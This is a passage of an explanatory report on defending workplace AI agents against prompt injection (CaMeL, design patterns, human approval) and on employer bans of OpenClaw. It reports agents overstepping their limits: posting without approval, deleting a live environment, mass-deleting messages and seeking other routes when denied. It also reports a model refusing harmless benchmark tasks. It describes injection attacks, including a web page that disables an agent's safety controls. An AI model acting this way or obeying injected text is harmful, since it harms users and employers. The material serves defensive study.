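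The company's rules have to deal with this, for example by allowing payments only to accounts in its register of suppliers and sending all other payments to the clerk. The software doesn't have to judge whether an email is trustworthy, because it records that the account number came from one. This resembles the NCSC's rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, except that CaMeL restricts individual values rather than the whole agent. The assistant can therefore read an invoice and pay it in the same task, as long as the email doesn't determine where the money goes.

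These limits also affect honest suppliers. A supplier that has really changed banks must wait for the clerk. If an invoice refers the reader to a website for the amount due, the assistant cannot pay it unless the privileged model's plan included visiting the site.

### Tests on simulated office work

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks involving email, calendars, files, banking, Slack messages and travel bookings. It also includes 35 goals for an attacker, who plants instructions in the material the agent reads. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted it for teams of agents, in which one agent takes the user's request and delegates parts of it to specialists. This change alone had little effect on how many tasks the models completed.

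Every agent in the team then ran under CaMeL with no rules configured, so the results show only the effect of the fixed plan.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 54% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 38% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
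| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 42% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 28% | 13% | 2.1% | 0% |

With the fixed plan, GPT-4.1 completed about half as many tasks, while GPT-5.5's success rate fell by only 13 percentage points. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that more capable models are less affected by the constraints. Even so, GPT-5.5 failed 26 of the 97 tasks instead of 13, and an employee would probably notice an assistant that fails twice as often. Fable 5's result is harder to interpret because the model often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because the simulated environment resembled an attack. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its success rate fell from 91 to 84 per cent, a difference of three tasks that could be due to chance.

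The cost also depends on the work. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost only 5 points under CaMeL, while Fable 5 lost 21.

None of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so on this benchmark the fixed plan reduced usefulness with no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune. The benchmark's attacks don't adapt to their target, and participants in a large public competition found successful attacks against every frontier model tested.

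Attacks that adapt can greatly change the results. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite injections over six rounds, using only reports of whether each version had worked. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard had stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but 28 per cent of the rewritten ones succeeded. CaMeL follows a fixed plan and doesn't need to recognise an attack, so rewording the injection doesn't help an attacker add a step. For a model as resistant as GPT-5.5, the case for using CaMeL despite its drawbacks depends on attacks that the standard benchmark does not include.

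The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL exploited the handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of agents to send a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both kept to their plans. But the agent in charge pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email.

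Trouble spreads the same way in the six agencies' procurement scenario. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by making agents pass outside data separately from instructions. No attack succeeded after that, but GPT-5.5's task success rate fell further, from 73 to 66 per cent.

Running costs seem to be a smaller obstacle. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a cost of $5.40, or about 32 cents a task, for 17 tasks on a simulated computer with up to five attempts at each. Another design, Fides, cost $76.07. Neither figure includes the cost of running the main model, which ran on the researchers' own machines.

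### Work that does not follow a plan

AgentDojo suits CaMeL because an agent can plan most of the tasks before it reads any outside text. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan, and wrote 60 new tasks that all require one. An agent buying something online might reach a checkout page with an instruction to log in first. The agent has to follow that instruction to finish the job, even though it comes from outside text.

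CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52 per cent and Claude Sonnet 3.5 60 per cent. CaMeL's score was nearly inevitable because Li and colleagues chose tasks that a fixed plan cannot handle. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which ruled out the obvious remedy of having the user approve new steps. The result shows how a fixed plan affects open-ended work, but the experiment did not measure how much office work is open-ended.

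An assistant's overall success rate depends heavily on how much of the work is open-ended. If it completed 73 per cent of the tasks it could plan and none of the open-ended ones, it would complete 66 per cent of all tasks in an office where a tenth of the work was open-ended, and 44 per cent where two fifths was.

More flexible limits have similar trouble. Progent updates the list of tools that an agent may use as the task proceeds. In Ma and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, it lowered scores by at most 7 points. On Li and colleagues' tasks, it cut GPT-4o's success rate from 53 to 7 per cent. They found that it struggled to assign the right permissions when the agent had many tools, and that its mistakes accumulated over long tasks until it had blocked almost every useful tool. With DRIFT, which starts with a plan but can approve departures from it, the success rate was 30 per cent. A limit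 that has little effect on performance in a small test may therefore reduce it sharply in a company that connects its agent to dozens of systems.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, likewise finds that most of them cannot support tasks where the right action depends on what the agent reads.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, accept this loss from the start. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can be reliably safe, and ask what narrower agents can do. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six design patterns that achieve this to some degree. Their case studies illustrate most of the losses in the last column, and the rest follow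 from how the patterns work.

| Pattern | How it works | Work it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that the developers did not foresee, and any task that requires reading a result |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Tasks where one result determines the next action |
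| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Work that requires reading several documents together |
| Dual LLM | The planning model passes outside text along without seeing it | Tasks where the planner must judge what a text says |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside data | Steps that the program did not anticipate |
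| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Answers that depend on details of the request |

CaMeL is an example of code-then-execute. An invoice assistant could also use map-reduce, with one model per file classifying only whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file could then cause its model to misclassify it as an invoice, but could not make the assistant send out other documents.

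Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email and calendar assistant would lose little usefulness by following a fixed plan, because its choice of actions should very rarely depend on what a stranger has written. That seems right for paying routine invoices but less convincing for disputed ones, where the clerk might check a delivery note, write to the warehouse and then ask the supplier for a credit note, depending on each reply. The clerk could handle disputes herself, and the company would still get much of the assistant's benefit.

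### How well people approve actions

Most of these designs still send some actions to a person for approval, such as a payment to an account that is not in the register. The six agencies also want a person to approve high-stakes actions, but this protects the company only if the person reads what she approves.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and some follow-up work. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for.

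The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 40 per cent of the unrequested ones. Thirty let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. Approving an unrequested action wasn't always a mistake, since a call to the airport might be welcome. The participants also had none of their own money or data at stake, so they may have been less careful than a clerk would be.

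Another 35 people first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never act, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They faced fewer prompts during the day, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but allowed 60 per cent of the unrequested actions. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison is not fully randomised. An employer could set more "never" rules itself, but it would have to predict which actions its staff need.

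At 8 seconds each, a clerk could approve 300 payments in 40 minutes. Waiting for approval may take more time than giving it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that its coding agent used to ask by default before every file change and command, so a developer could not start a large task and walk away. In auto mode, software makes these decisions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the change applies to the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, and that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25 per cent more pull requests. This is the closest available estimate of how much human approval reduces output in real work. It comes from the company that sells the tool, and it is probably too high if the most productive developers were the first to switch.

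Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. But when testers in Anthropic's study were shown commands known to be dangerous, they stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 per cent, according to a blog post by Hyrax. They stopped about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that attention falls as prompts accumulate. Anthropic's automatic classifier stopped 89 per cent of the same commands, but that result does not show how well it would do against an attacker who adapts to it.

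Part of the problem is that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A person cannot tell from a script's name what the script will do. Payments should be easier to check than commands if the prompt shows the supplier, the amount and whether the account number has changed.

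Asking less often may also help. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, compared with 3 per cent of individual prompts. The difference suggests that people read plans more carefully, although some rejections may be requests for a better plan. Approving a plan would not protect the clerk from the altered invoice, though, because the plan to pay today's invoices is what she asked for, and the wrong account number appears only when the program runs.

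### Setting up limits and getting people to accept them

A company that adopts such a design also has to configure it. To get CaMeL working reasonably well, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the exact format of every tool's output, because the privileged model writes its program without seeing any results. They regard this as a modest, one-time job. But they wrote no rules about payments or private data, so their test doesn't cover the work of writing such rules or the legitimate tasks the rules would block. A growing company would also have to keep doing this work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes, which isolate an agent's tools, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability.

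Software could do some of this automatically. Yan used a language model to sort 120 tools by what they can do, then simulated rules that each forbade one kind of action. The rules missed 14 per cent of the tools they should have stopped and blocked 4 per cent of those they should have allowed. Yan concludes that the method is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

Permission limits can also fail to keep an agent to its task. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported that agents sometimes did more than they were asked while staying within the permitted workspace, much as the gym-goer's assistant did. The study also notes that agents look for another route when a user denies a request. The clerk who refuses one action may therefore face several more prompts.

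None of these experiments gave people a limited assistant for their everyday work while a less restricted one was within reach. The closest evidence is about people who remove the limits from a tool they already have. Claude Code has a setting that skips all permission checks, and Anthropic says some developers use it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and found that the user's review had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of those 105, and some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

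People who choose automatic approval stay with the approved tool, so an employer that allows the setting can still see how they use it but loses the protection of permission prompts. Claude Code also lets companies manage permissions centrally. If an employer used this to enforce the prompts, some of these people would put up with them and others might install an unapproved agent.

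## Company bans and agent incidents

In early 2026, OpenClaw, a free and less restricted agent that anyone could install on an ordinary computer, became popular within weeks. Several technology companies soon forbade their staff to use it at work. These bans are the closest thing to a real test of restricting agents. They show that employers were willing to refuse a popular agent while others experimented with it, but it is not publicly known how many employees obeyed. The best-documented incidents at employers involved tools that the employers had approved.

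### What OpenClaw does and how it spread

The developer Peter Steinberger launched OpenClaw in November 2025 as Clawdbot and later renamed it twice. Users give it instructions through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Slack. The South Korean outlet Financial News (2026) explained that it can read information on the computer and control the mouse and keyboard. It can therefore use most of the programs and accounts that the user can.

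OpenClaw also acts without new instructions. It reads a checklist on its owner's computer every 30 minutes by default and decides whether anything needs attention, according to an explainer from United Nations University. Incoming messages and other events can also trigger it. If the accounts clerk connected it to her work email and wrote "deal with new invoices" on the checklist, it would open strangers' emails all night with her authority to pay.

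Users extend the agent with *skills*, packages of instructions and sometimes scripts that other users share on a site called ClawHub. Willison (2026), who proposed the two-model design that CaMeL builds on, warned on 30 January that a skill could steal its user's cryptocurrency. Because of prompt injection, he also picked this kind of software as the most likely to cause a "Challenger disaster", a reference to the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986.

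OpenClaw's lack of limits attracted many users. Ben Seri, a co-founder of the security company Zafran, told Fortune (2026) that "the only rule is that it has no rules". An approved tool with tight permissions may be a poor substitute for these users.

Willison noted that the project had over 114,000 stars on GitHub after two months. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than use. *OpenClaw* (Yahalom, 2026), a post from the security company Astrix, gives better evidence of use at work. Astrix had just warned customers that their employees were running the agent on company computers. The managers in the Australian interview study had reported no unsanctioned agents, but Astrix's discovery shows that some other employers had them. Yahalom doesn't say how many, and Astrix has a commercial interest in the problem. The post appeared on 2 February, a week before the South Korean bans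 made the news.

### What security researchers found

Researchers at DepthFirst found that a malicious web page could take control of OpenClaw. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, the page could steal the agent's access token, connect to the agent, switch off its safety controls and run any command. Setting the agent to accept connections only from its own computer did not prevent the attack, because the victim's browser made the connection. The developers fixed the flaw in late January, a few days before it became public.

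Many of the installations Astrix found were seriously misconfigured. In several cases, an attacker could have controlled the employee's computer remotely and used exposed keys to get into the company's Salesforce, GitHub and Slack accounts. Trellix's *When Agents Go Rogue* reports that attackers were already exploiting OpenClaw installations in late January and February, and that its investigation began with a campaign against ClawHub.

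Fixing all these flaws would not have made the agent safe from prompt injection. OpenClaw can read private data, take in text from strangers and send information out, a combination that one researcher called a "lethal trifecta", according to The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*. A stranger could therefore email the agent an instruction and receive stolen data in reply.

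### How employers restricted it

By 9 February, the South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had told staff not to use OpenClaw at work. Kakao's notice covered its internal network and work devices. Financial News called these the first formal bans on a specific AI tool by Korean companies since the restrictions on the Chinese model DeepSeek a year earlier. Not everyone in South Korea agreed with the bans. The Asia Business Daily also reported praise for the agent's usefulness and a call to build and test as much as possible.

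Meta and other technology companies banned OpenClaw from company devices, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta bans OpenClaw over security fears*, which drew on a WIRED report. Meta staff who ran the agent on a work laptop risked dismissal. Valere, a software consultancy, banned it and then gave a team 60 days to work out how to make it safe for business. NexGenData, in *What Valere's 60-Day Experiment Will Reveal About AI Agent Security*, welcomed that inquiry as an alternative to a simple ban. Other companies tested the agent on a separate machine or on isolated cloud systems.

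Chinese authorities sent notices to government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks. Some notices only required approval before use, while others forbade certain employees to install OpenClaw on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network. Several organisations had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. Meanwhile, local governments from Shenzhen to Wuxi offered subsidies to startups that built on OpenClaw, and Tencent and Alibaba released their own versions. The invoice game roughly predicts this pattern of restriction where a mistake would do the most harm and deployment elsewhere.

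These rules have different weaknesses. A ban on work devices does not stop the clerk from forwarding invoices to an agent at home. On a separate test machine, the agent runs but can't reach the company's data, so the effect is like a very strict permission limit. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to learn how OpenClaw works, but it doesn't help someone who wants her inbox cleared. A threat of dismissal may deter new users, but it also gives anyone who has already installed the agent a reason to hide it. The Chinese instruction to report existing installations at least gave security staff a chance to remove them.

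Massive, a company that sells access to a network of home internet connections, restricted its staff's use of OpenClaw, then pursued the business opportunity by building a product for it. Massive advertises the product, ClawPod, as a way for OpenClaw agents to browse the web through those connections, so that websites "see normal traffic, not a bot". This makes it harder for other companies to keep agents off their websites, though Massive says it blocks more than five million domains and suspends abusive accounts.

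### What the companies did later in 2026

Most of these employers did not give up agents. By 23 March, Meta's staff had MyClaw, an internal tool with access to their files and chat logs, and Second Brain, which used Anthropic's Claude to organise tasks, according to The Next Web (2026). MyClaw could contact colleagues or their agents on an employee's behalf, according to eWeek's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent to Help Lead Meta*. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, says Naver gave it to its whole engineering organisation. Digital Today reported that Kakao connected OpenClaw to PlayMCP, its platform for outside developers. That opened a product to customers' agents, but it does not mean Kakao lifted the ban for its own staff. Valere does not seem to have published the results of its inquiry.

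Nearly a year after the launch, Lin (2026) acknowledged in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, a post on the project's own blog, that real deployment of such agents "remains limited", and wrote that IT departments in most organisations ban them by default. He based this on feedback from organisations, not a survey, and he was announcing a product meant to overcome their objections. If he is right, competition has not forced most employers to accept OpenClaw, though it may have pushed them towards other agents, as Naver's purchase of Claude Code could suggest.

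The new product, OpenClaw Enterprise, adds central management, isolation and detailed permissions. Red Hat and OpenAI are testing it internally. OpenAI, which had recently paused tool-based work with its most capable models, was already running OpenClaw agents with full access to codebases. One of its engineers described an agent that can trace a fault, write a fix and merge it into the product. An employer that approves OpenClaw can therefore still give it the kind of permission the security agencies advise against.

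It is unclear whether anyone at Meta, Naver, Kakao or Danggeun evaded the bans. Astrix found OpenClaw on company computers, but Yahalom does not say whether those companies had forbidden it. The security company Adversa AI argues against bans by comparing OpenClaw with ChatGPT. Some employers banned ChatGPT three years earlier, but employees kept trying to use it, and most organisations later accepted similar tools. The early bans were not necessarily a mistake, because employers may have been waiting for products they could control.

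### Samsung's ban on chatbots

Samsung Electronics is the best-known example from that earlier period. *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) reported that Samsung's chip division found three cases in April 2023 in which engineers had put sensitive company information into ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2023), one employee uploaded confidential source code to get help with a faulty database, and another uploaded an entire meeting to get minutes.

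Samsung had previously allowed its engineers to use ChatGPT, according to KED Global, so the leaks came before the ban and did not result from it, although critics of bans sometimes explain such leaks that way. The permission presumably did not cover uploading secrets, but the company had no reliable way to prevent it.

Samsung's new rule applied to the division that makes phones and other consumer products. It forbade ChatGPT, Google Bard and Bing's chatbot on computers, tablets and phones at work. Outside work, employees could use chatbots but could not enter company information or personal information related to their jobs, although Samsung would have had trouble checking this on home computers. Employees who broke the rule could be fired.

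Samsung said the ban was temporary and would last until it had security measures for using generative AI safely. It was also reportedly developing its own tools for translation, summarising documents and writing software, tasks employees might otherwise use a chatbot for, but employees had to wait for these tools.

It is unclear what Samsung Electronics now allows. Its affiliate Samsung SDS was expanding its use of Claude in June 2026, according to Edaily, but that does not establish the parent company's rules. The published accounts also give no figures for chatbot use before and after the ban, so they don't show whether staff complied or switched to using chatbots on their own phones.

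### When the employer had approved the tool

In March 2026, a Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta employees could see company and user data they weren't authorised to access. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

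The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, which drew on internal messages and an incident report, attributed the exposure to an agent acting without approval. Meta placed more responsibility on the employee. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said the agent only gave an answer, and the engineer who acted on it would have prevented the incident by doing other checks. Clayton also said nobody mishandled user data. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that Meta had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

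Both accounts can be true. The agent exceeded its instructions, but it misused only its permission to post on a forum, which few companies would class as high-impact. The employee who changed the access settings caused the rest of the incident. A rule against unsupervised posting would have kept the answer off the forum, but the engineer might still have read it and passed it on.

The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that in mid-December 2025 engineers at Amazon Web Services let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers used, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The service interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Standard's summary of the report.

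Amazon answered that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the disruption. It also called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, Amazon had earlier said that a second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements can be true if that incident happened outside AWS.

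The argument about blame makes little difference to the case for permission limits. If the access controls were wrong, narrower access would have prevented the deletion whether a person or an agent attempted it. Amazon later required a colleague's review before anyone could access live systems, which is close to what the six agencies recommend. Amazon's comparison with a manual change doesn't settle whether an engineer with the same access would have chosen a less drastic fix.

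Another dispute followed in March 2026, over outages in Amazon's online shop. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times reported that a document for an internal meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the outages reviewed at the meeting involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed bad advice the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. This does not fully answer the report, because Amazon was describing outages from a single week, while the deleted line reportedly concerned several months.

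These incidents show that approving a tool does not remove the risk. They are weaker evidence about the danger that most concerns the agencies, because none of them involved an attacker. They also can't show that approved agents are more dangerous than unapproved ones, since nobody knows how many people used each kind without trouble.

### Confirmed harm and possible harm

Reports about OpenClaw often don't distinguish what attackers could do from what they have done. One example is the OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Its AI-generated summary mentions "incidents of data exposure", but the entry classifies the case as a hazard rather than an incident because the underlying article reported no actual harm.

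In late February, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, said that OpenClaw had suddenly begun deleting her messages in bulk, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Another user reported that it sent hundreds of unwanted messages after getting access to iMessage. The Verge places the deletions "at Meta" but does not say whether the inbox or computer belonged to the company, so the incident is not evidence that Yue broke Meta's ban.

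| Case | Had the employer approved the tool? | What happened | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw flaw fixed in January 2026 | Does not apply | Researchers showed that a web page could take over the agent | Widespread attacks using the flaw |
| OpenClaw at Astrix's customers | No | Employees installed it, often insecurely | That an attacker got in |
| Attacks that Trellix reported | Unclear | Attackers exploited OpenClaw installations | That an employer suffered a breach as a result |
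| Yue's messages | Unclear | The agent deleted messages in bulk | Any loss to Meta |
| Samsung, 2023 | Yes, but a chatbot | Engineers uploaded confidential information | That an outsider misused it |
| Meta's in-house agent | Yes | Staff had unauthorised access to data for almost two hours | That anyone misused the data |
| Amazon Web Services | Yes | A customer service went down | How far the agent's judgement was to blame |

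To show that an unapproved agent caused a breach, investigators would have to establish that an employee used it for work without approval, that an attacker using the agent or a mistake by the agent exposed the employer's data or systems, and that this would not have happened otherwise. No case in the table meets all of these conditions. The Trellix report is the most worrying because it describes real attackers, but an installation they exploited could belong to a hobbyist with no company data on the machine. Breaches of this kind may well have happened without becoming public.

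### Why so few cases become public

The lack of news about employees evading the bans at Naver or Kakao is very weak evidence that the bans worked. Undetected evasion would produce no news, and an employer that caught someone would have little reason to announce it.

The absence of news about staff evading a company's ban is weak evidence that they obeyed it. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that staff evade the ban and, if they do, a 2 per cent chance that this becomes public within a year. After a year without news, the probability that nobody evaded the ban rises only from 50 to about 50.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98)).

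Reported incidents can also make approved tools look worse than they are. An employer usually has logs for its own agent and has staff who investigate when something breaks. Meta had an incident report that a journalist could obtain. If an employee had copied the same wrong advice from a chatbot on her phone, Meta might have recorded only her mistake.

Suppose approved agents cause 100 incidents and employers trace 80 of them to an agent, while unapproved agents cause 200 and employers trace only 20. If one in twenty traced incidents reaches the press, the public will hear of four incidents with approved agents and one with an unapproved agent, even though unapproved agents caused twice as many.

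Other pressures instead increase coverage of agent incidents. Security companies sell protection against unsanctioned agents, so they look for them and publicise what they find. A story about a famous company's rogue agent also attracts more readers than one about an AI assistant that a clerk at a small firm used safely for a year. A count of news reports cannot be corrected for these pressures, because nobody knows how strong each one is.

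Companies such as Astrix could provide better evidence, because they can already detect OpenClaw on their customers' computers. Comparing how many computers had it before and after each customer's ban would at least show whether a ban removes a well-known agent from the machines an employer controls.

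## Research on why employees break security rules

If an employer bans OpenClaw and then finds it on fewer computers, staff may have given the agent up or moved it to their own machines. Research on older security rules offers some guidance. In interviews, employees often say they broke a rule to get their work done, which supports the displacement objection. But monitoring has also changed what people do, most clearly in workplaces where they could not easily get around it. The main studies predate agents, so their findings may not apply to the accounts clerk and her assistant.

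### The effort a rule demands

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two companies for *The Compliance Budget*, asking why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the burden of following a rule against the benefits to themselves and the company. The researchers concluded that compliance declines once it takes more effort than a person is willing to make, a limit they call the *compliance budget*. They advise managers to use that budget for the rules that matter most.

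Suppose, using invented numbers, that the clerk will give 20 minutes a day to security, and that passwords, file encryption and warning messages already take 12. Approving 300 payments one at a time would take another 40 minutes, so she would look for a way around it. Approving them in batches might take 5 minutes, which fits in the 8 she has left. The budget idea also predicts that she would tolerate a stricter payment limit if her employer scrapped an unrelated chore, which would not follow if she judged each rule separately.

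Seventeen interviews can suggest this idea but not establish it. Employees who broke a rule may say it took too long because that sounds better than saying they did not care. Interviews also can't measure how large anyone's budget is. A stronger test would be to remove one security chore for a randomly chosen half of the staff and compare how closely the two halves follow the other rules.

Health workers give similar reasons for using unapproved AI. In a survey commissioned by Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells information tools to hospitals, 45 per cent of the care providers who had used such tools said their main reason was a faster workflow. Another 24 per cent said the unapproved tool worked better than the approved ones. This second group is small, because only 17 per cent of about 500 respondents had used unapproved AI and half the respondents were administrators. Their answers are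 relevant to permission limits because they found the approved tools inadequate, but the survey asked about functionality in general, so missing permissions may have had nothing to do with their choice.

### Home-made protection

Employees who break a security rule don't always ignore the danger behind it. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational organisation. They found a third response besides the compliance and non-compliance described in earlier research, and named it *shadow security*. Security-conscious employees who thought they couldn't follow the official policy made up an alternative that suited their work better, usually without the knowledge of security staff or senior managers.

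A clerk who is not allowed to put contracts into a chatbot might delete the supplier's name and bank details and paste in the rest. She has broken the rule but removed much of the risk. The protection depends on how well she understands that risk, though, and she may leave in a project name that identifies the supplier.

If many employees behave like this, an unsanctioned user is less dangerous than a count of violations implies, and the relative risk in the 1,000-employee example falls. The interviews don't show how many do. They come from one organisation, and people who admit to breaking a rule have a reason to present themselves as careful.

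Researchers who watch people at work depend less on such accounts. CPS-VO's *Science of Human Circumvention of Security* (2015) describes a study of hospitals in which researchers interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, shadowed clinicians and spoke to 19 security and IT specialists. They recorded dozens of ways staff got around security rules, and judged that the clinicians were professionals trying to do their jobs despite the rules. The study shows that capable, well-meaning people get around security rules, but because the researchers were looking for workarounds, it doesn't show how often staff obeyed.

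Employers can also learn from shadow security. If half the finance department deletes names from contracts before using a chatbot, the department needs help with contracts, and its staff have already identified one of the risks. The employer could provide an approved tool that removes the names. But staff have to be willing to admit what they do, and a threat of dismissal makes them less willing.

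### Excuses and the fear of punishment

Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013) observed in *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* that many employers still rely on forbidding behaviour and punishing those who disobey. This follows *deterrence theory*, which holds that people break a rule less often if they expect to be caught and punished.

In *Neutralization*, Siponen and Vance (2010) tested this theory against another from criminology. In the 1950s, the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that young offenders mostly accept society's rules but use excuses to suspend them. Siponen and Vance studied six such excuses among office workers.

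| Excuse | What the clerk might tell herself |
|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "Nobody explained the rule to me." |
| Denial of injury | "It's one invoice, and no one will be harmed." |
| Defence of necessity | "I can't meet the deadline any other way." |
| Condemning the rule-makers | "The people who wrote this have never paid an invoice." |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | "My team is relying on me." |
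| The ledger | "I follow all the other rules, so I've earned this." |

Siponen and Vance asked participants to read short stories about an employee who breaks a security rule and say how likely they would be to do the same. Those who found excuses for breaking the rule more acceptable were more likely to say they would break it. Fear of punishment did not significantly predict the answers once Siponen and Vance took the excuses into account.

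Punishment may still work despite this result. If almost everyone at a company expects the same mild reprimand, differences in fear can't explain who breaks the rules, but a harsher penalty might still reduce violations across the company. It is also uncertain whether the excuses lead people to break rules, since someone who already intends to break a rule will find the excuses more convincing. And participants reported what they would do in a story, a weakness shared by the Software AG survey about defying a ban.

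Some employees break security rules without knowing it. In interviews by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, managers at Australian infrastructure organisations attributed most incidents with AI to a lack of awareness. Staff were unsure which tools their employer had approved or what counted as sensitive information. Vendors added to the confusion by switching on AI features inside approved software, and some employees took executives' enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment. Many organisations had mandatory training on generative AI, but it rarely covered unapproved use. Penalties can't deter employees who think they are following the rules, but a clear list of approved tools might help them immediately.

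### Evidence that punishment and monitoring work

Other studies find more support for deterrence. *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse* (D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta, 2009) surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies. People who knew more about their employer's policies, training and monitoring said they were less likely to misuse its systems. The expected severity of punishment had more effect than the expected chance of getting caught.

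Trang and Brendel (2019) combined many such results in *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research*. They found that punishment has an overall effect on rule-breaking, and that the effect is stronger when the violation is malicious and in cultures where people readily accept hierarchy or try hard to avoid uncertainty. A clerk who wants to clear her inbox has no malicious purpose, so on these findings, threats should influence her less than they would influence a thief.

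Evidence of what people did is more convincing than their stated intentions. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 restaurants belonging to five firms that introduced software to detect theft by staff. The restaurants adopted it on different dates, so those still waiting served as a comparison group. Theft fell and productivity rose after the software arrived, mainly because workers changed their behaviour rather than because the firms replaced them.

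Monitoring can also reduce compliance after it ends. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) examined 71 hospital units that used radio tags to record whether staff cleaned their hands. Compliance rose sharply when individual monitoring began, then gradually declined. It fell below its original level in units that stopped monitoring. Staff may have come to treat hand hygiene as something they did because they were monitored. An employer that tracks AI use for six months after a ban and then stops could see the same drop.

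In both cases, the employer could observe the place where people followed or broke the rule. A waiter who steals through the till has to use the till, and a nurse has to clean her hands on the ward. But the clerk can avoid her employer's software by using a chatbot on her phone. The studies therefore support monitoring company laptops more than a ban that also depends on what people do with their own devices.

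Some older evidence also supports technical barriers. Straub (1990), in *Effective IS Security*, surveyed 1,211 organisations and found less computer abuse at those that combined deterrent procedures with preventive software. The survey could not rule out that better-run organisations had both more controls and less abuse. It also predates smartphones, so employees rarely carried a device they could use instead when a work computer blocked a program.

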